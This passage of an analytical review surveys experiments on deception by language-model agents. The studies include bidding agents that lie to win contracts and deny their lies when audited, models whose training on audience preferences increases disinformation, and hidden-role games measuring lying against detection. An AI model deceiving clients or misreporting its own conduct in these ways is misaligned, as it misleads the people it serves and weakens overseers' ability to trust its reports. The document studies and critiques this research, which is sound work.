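| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% |
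| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 6% → 46% | 94% → 98% |

When the instructions did not mention lying, the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%, while the share of sessions with a falsehood rose only from 88% to 94%. The agents were already lying in almost every session, so a switch from honesty to deceit cannot explain the higher win rate. They did lie somewhat more within each session, as the average number of false claims rose from 3.3 to 3.7 and the share of turns containing one rose from 48% to 63%. They may also have become more persuasive in ways unrelated to lying.

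In the single-round contests behind the "before" figures, the two bidders' win rates never add up to more than 16%, although the client had instructions to name a winner. Ying and colleagues do not explain this, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Honest advice, transfer and self-recognition

The researchers then compared three kinds of revision, using Gemini, Kimi and Qwen in ten of the scenarios. All the agents here had permission to lie. Some revised their instructions without further advice. The researchers told others to win by being the best option and warned them that being caught lying would ruin their reputation. They told a third group to win at all costs and put ethics second.

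Agents given honest advice could also win. Gemini won every contest after this kind of revision, while Kimi won 90% after the advice to deceive. Ying and colleagues conclude that honesty can succeed but requires more elaborate rhetoric. With honest advice, about 40% of turns still contained a falsehood, roughly half the share that Gemini and Qwen reached without advice. Yet Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7 without advice. Ying and colleagues treat this number as a measure of rhetorical effort, but by their definition it counts deceptive claims. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence of how honest bidders would do.

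Ying and colleagues also tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Unrevised agents won 11–22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won all nine new scenarios with strategies from the advice to deceive, while Qwen won six of the nine (67%) with a strategy from the honest advice. Ying and colleagues infer that deception is a general skill, whereas honesty has to fit the situation. That is plausible, because a deceptive agent can promise whatever a client wants, while an honest agent can offer only its real strengths. The evidence is thin, however, because a difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance.

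Most of the lying seems to have been deliberate. In their private reflections, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%, even without advice to deceive. When the researchers later asked agents whether they had deceived anyone, those given honest advice or no advice admitted every falsehood the auditor had found. After being advised to deceive, Gemini recognised only 67% of its falsehoods and Qwen 70%.

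Ying and colleagues call this self-deception. It could also be ordinary deception, since an agent that has just read that ethics come second might lie about having lied. Or the agents may have used a narrower definition than the auditor did. Kimi, for example, described one misleading statement as "bluffing", which it called normal in bargaining. Von Hippel and Trivers argued that people deceive themselves because it makes them more convincing. To test that idea in AI agents, researchers would have to check whether agents that fail to recognise their own lies also persuade more clients.

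### Whether deception was evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues also claim that deception emerged as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that a few individuals behaving differently could not displace. Testing this requires a population in which successful strategies become more common, which the bidding experiment did not have. One agent revised its instructions once, against a rival that did not revise its own. The first agent's advantage might disappear if the rival improved too, as in Humphrey's ratchet.

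The researchers also did not test whether honest bidders could invade a population of liars. They could hardly have shown honesty giving way to deception, because every model lied in at least 84% of sessions from the start. The models may have learned to lie in training, or the task may have encouraged it immediately. The online shop example does encourage it, because neither bidder can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget, and the client had instructions to check whether the bidders had explicitly promised to do so.

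The experiment's most important omission is that the client never discovered the lies. Real clients notice when a 14-day project takes 21 days. Suppose a contract is worth 10 units and lying raises a bidder's chance of winning it from 30% to 50%. If nobody ever discovers the lie, the liar averages 5 units per bid and the honest bidder 3. But if clients discover half of the lies in the contracts they award, and each discovery costs the bidder 10 units of future business, the liar averages only 2.5 units, less than the honest bidder. Agents given the honest advice were warned that being caught would ruin their reputation, but this could not happen in the experiment.

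In McNally and Jackson's model, a stable mixture requires deception to work less well as it spreads. A client that learned from experience would eventually ignore promises that every bidder makes, and might ask for references or a penalty clause instead. Honest bidders who could offer these would then have an advantage. The bidding experiment is good evidence that these models readily lie when a lie helps them win and nobody can check, but it does not show that such lying would persist in a market where clients learn.

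### Training models on what audiences prefer

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to selection because the audience's choices determined what a model learned next. They used two small, publicly downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all run by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

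Training usually made the messages more popular. A trained model that was no better than its original version would win 50% of the contests between them. Llama's trained versions won about 56% of the sales contests, but Qwen's won barely more than 50%. The trained models won 52–55% of the election contests and 52–58% of the social media contests.

GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of objectionable content. The table shows the share of messages in which it found each kind.

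| Content | Model | Before training | After training on choices | After training on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
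| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Objectionable content became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. These lies are small, but they could mislead a customer or reader.

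Some of the best-known figures from this study sound larger than they are. El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three extra posts in every hundred. Their abstract also sets a 4.9% gain in votes beside a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the gain is Llama's and the rise is Qwen's. (Populist rhetoric is not necessarily deceptive, so that row is weaker evidence than the others.)

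Popularity and deceit also did not always increase together. Llama's posts attracted more readers while containing less disinformation. Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost no customers by doing so.

A simple calculation suggests that the audience's preferences cannot explain the largest increase. Before training, 1.7% of Qwen's posts contained disinformation. Even if the audience had chosen the false post from every pair that contained exactly one, only about 3.3% of the chosen posts would have contained disinformation. If it had chosen the false post in 60% of those pairs, the figure would have been about 2.0%. The trained models reached 4.0% and 4.8%. With about 1,000 test articles, chance could account for some of this gap, but probably not all.

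Much of the increase therefore seems to have come from what training did to the model. Training on lively posts may, for example, have made it more likely to invent details. In terms of the Price equation, this is a change during copying rather than selection for deceit. Researchers could separate the two effects by also training a model on randomly chosen messages. Either effect is bad for a company that trains its agents this way, because it would unintentionally get a less truthful agent.

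El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This shows that success with simulated customers can carry over to human ones, but not that people preferred the misleading pitches. Like Ying and colleagues' client, they could not check the claims or punish a false one later.

### Lying compared with detecting

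How much deception survives selection depends partly on whether detectors improve as fast as liars. Most experiments on this question use party games with hidden roles. In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, a few players secretly eliminate the others, who try to identify them from conversation and vote them out.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between GPT-4o agents with 28 earlier games between people. GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts and guessed which two players were the mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52% of its readings of AI games and 59% of its readings of human games. It named both correctly in 8% of its readings of AI games and 13% of its readings of human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that the AI agents deceive better than people.

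That conclusion is too strong. The detector read each game up to four times, after successive days of play, and the gap between 52% and 59% could be due to chance even if every reading had been independent. Random guessing would also have been slightly more accurate on the human games, which had fewer players on average. By the fourth day, the detector did better on the AI games than on the human ones, although few games lasted that long. By the published averages, AI games ran to about 30,000 words and human games to about 430, so the AI mafia may have been harder to find because of the length. Human judges might also have reached different verdicts.

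In *WOLF* (2025), Agarwal, Rana and colleagues measured lying and detection statement by statement in 100 games of Werewolf between AI agents. Each speaker privately recorded whether its statement was deceptive, and the other players judged it. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and the rest had no winner. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right about 72% of the time, but a player who called every statement deceptive would have done about as well, because speakers had labelled roughly 70% of all statements as deceptive.

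Players became more suspicious of werewolves as a game went on, from about 52% to 62%, while their suspicion of ordinary villagers hardly changed. This suggests that longer acquaintance helps agents detect deception, as it does people. But the figures should be treated carefully, because the abstract gives the werewolves' rate of deception as 31%, while in the detailed results the werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive. The villagers' rate was almost as high, which suggests that the label covered ordinary caution as well as lies.

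### Evasion, false claims and false behaviour

The form of a lie affects how easily others can catch it. In WOLF, speakers who admitted deception described 45% of their deceptive statements as omissions and 10% as complete fabrications. Other players flagged 57.5% of the omissions and 40.1% of the fabrications, which contradicts Agarwal and colleagues' claim that omissions tend to escape notice.

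*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Milkowski and Weninger in which AI players of Among Us, a similar game, relied on equivocation rather than outright lies. Ahn and colleagues found the opposite in a version of the game they built inside Minecraft, where agents also move about and see one another. They classified deceptive acts partly with Whiten and Byrne's categories for primates. In their first 192 games, about 92% of verbal deceptions involved a false claim, such as an invented alibi or a false accusation, while just over 1% were equivocation. How often agents equivocate rather than lie therefore seems to depend on the game and on how researchers classify what players say.

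About 60% of the deceptive acts in those games did not involve speech. Killers pretended to do innocent players' chores or waited until nobody was watching. In a later comparison, the three most successful models pretended to do chores 6.6 times as often as the three least successful. These acts are much closer than false statements to what the baboon did when it stared across the valley, and a detector limited to conversation would miss them. But some of them may reflect general skill at the game, since a killer that avoids witnesses also has to find its victims.

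### Whether detectors are keeping up

Training can make language models better at detecting deception. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 250 games of Avalon, with conversations written by language models. In each game, three good players try to identify two evil ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. The best trained version identified both evil players in 18 test games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, also got 18, GPT-5.6 Sol got 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 12. Random guessing would average about 4.

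The improvement carried over only partly to 20 games played by people. The best version from the first test identified both evil players in 35% of these games, compared with 20% before training, but other trained versions scored between 20% and 47%. All of them became better at judging players round by round.

One training run took only 25 to 35 hours on a single processor, which is encouraging for defenders. But the training relied on knowing who was lying in every game, and companies rarely have such complete records of real deception. The liars also could not change their tactics in response to the detector, so the experiment did not measure how deception adapts to detection.

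Agarwal and colleagues suspect that models improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception, but their experiment did not compare weaker models with stronger ones. Ahn and colleagues did, in 1,152 games among 12 models. Models that won more often as killers also won more often as innocent players, with a correlation of 0.71. In the first 192 games, however, the innocent side won 98 times by finishing its chores and only 7 times by voting out the killers. The correlation may therefore show mainly that capable models play well in both roles, rather than that detection keeps pace with deception.

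A better test would set liars and detectors from different years against each other. Detection is keeping up if this year's liars fool last year's detectors but not this year's, and falling behind if they fool both equally well.

### When agents remember past lies

Reputation gives an agent a reason to be honest only if others know what it did before and act on that knowledge. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), using a game with 20 agents, all run by GPT-5-mini. The agents built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours for resources and slowly used up a shared environment. In many runs, each agent announced whom, if anyone, it would attack in the next round. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did.

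When agents had no permission to lie, 44% of their announcements turned out false, compared with 65% when they had permission. Most of these lies were threats that the agent did not carry out, or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of cases.

The 44% is probably too high as a measure of lying, because it includes every agent that changed its mind. An agent may sincerely plan to attack a weak neighbour and then find that the neighbour has armed itself. The increase to 65% is better evidence of deliberate deception, since permission to lie should not make agents change their minds more often.

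In some runs, agents could also see how truthful each neighbour had been. With this information, they made false announcements about as often overall, but less often promised peace and then attacked. Groups with this information also preserved more of the environment. When agents had no permission to lie, 54% of it remained, compared with 40% in groups without the information.

One reason may be that a bad record had few consequences. An agent could not leave an unreliable neighbour for a better one, as a reef fish can leave a cleaner that bites. The agents also did not revise their instructions between games, so a strategy that failed because of its reputation was just as common in the next game. A stronger test would let agents choose their partners, or let an auditor expose some of the lies, and then measure whether deception declined.

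Even unreliable announcements had some value. At the highest starting levels of resources, 40% of runs without announcements ended with the environment exhausted, compared with 7% of runs that had them. With announcements, however, individual agents were less likely to survive, and attacks were slightly more frequent. The announcements may have been informative enough to be worth heeding, as alarm calls can be even when they are often false, but the results do not show how the agents used them.

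### Ability, incentive and selection

These experiments answer different questions about deception, depending on who asked for it and what success changed.

| Experiment | Who asked for deception? | Could the targets adapt? | What did success change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging robots | Nobody | Yes, over generations | Which genes the next generation inherited |
| Bidding agents | Nobody in some runs; in others the instructions permitted it or the advice encouraged it | No | The agent's own instructions, once |
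| Models trained on audience choices | Nobody, and the instructions asked for truth | No | The model's training data, once |
| Hidden-role games | The rules of the game | Yes, during a game | Nothing in later games |
| Resource game | Nobody, or the instructions permitted it | Yes, when they could see past records | Nothing in later games |

Hidden-role games provide evidence that models can deceive. Playing a werewolf well requires lying, so a model's lies in the game say little about how it would behave when working for a customer. The bidding and resource games are better evidence of how incentives affect lying, because agents lied without being told to when a lie might help them.

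Only the robot experiment followed selection over many generations, and its robots could do little more than hide a light. The models trained on audience choices went through one round of a similar process, in which deceit increased partly for reasons other than the audience's preferences. To find out what selection would do to capable agents, researchers could start with honest and deceptive agents in known proportions, let clients discover some of the lies, and copy each agent according to the business it wins. Repeating this over many rounds with different rates of discovery would show when deceivers take over, die out or settle at a stable share.
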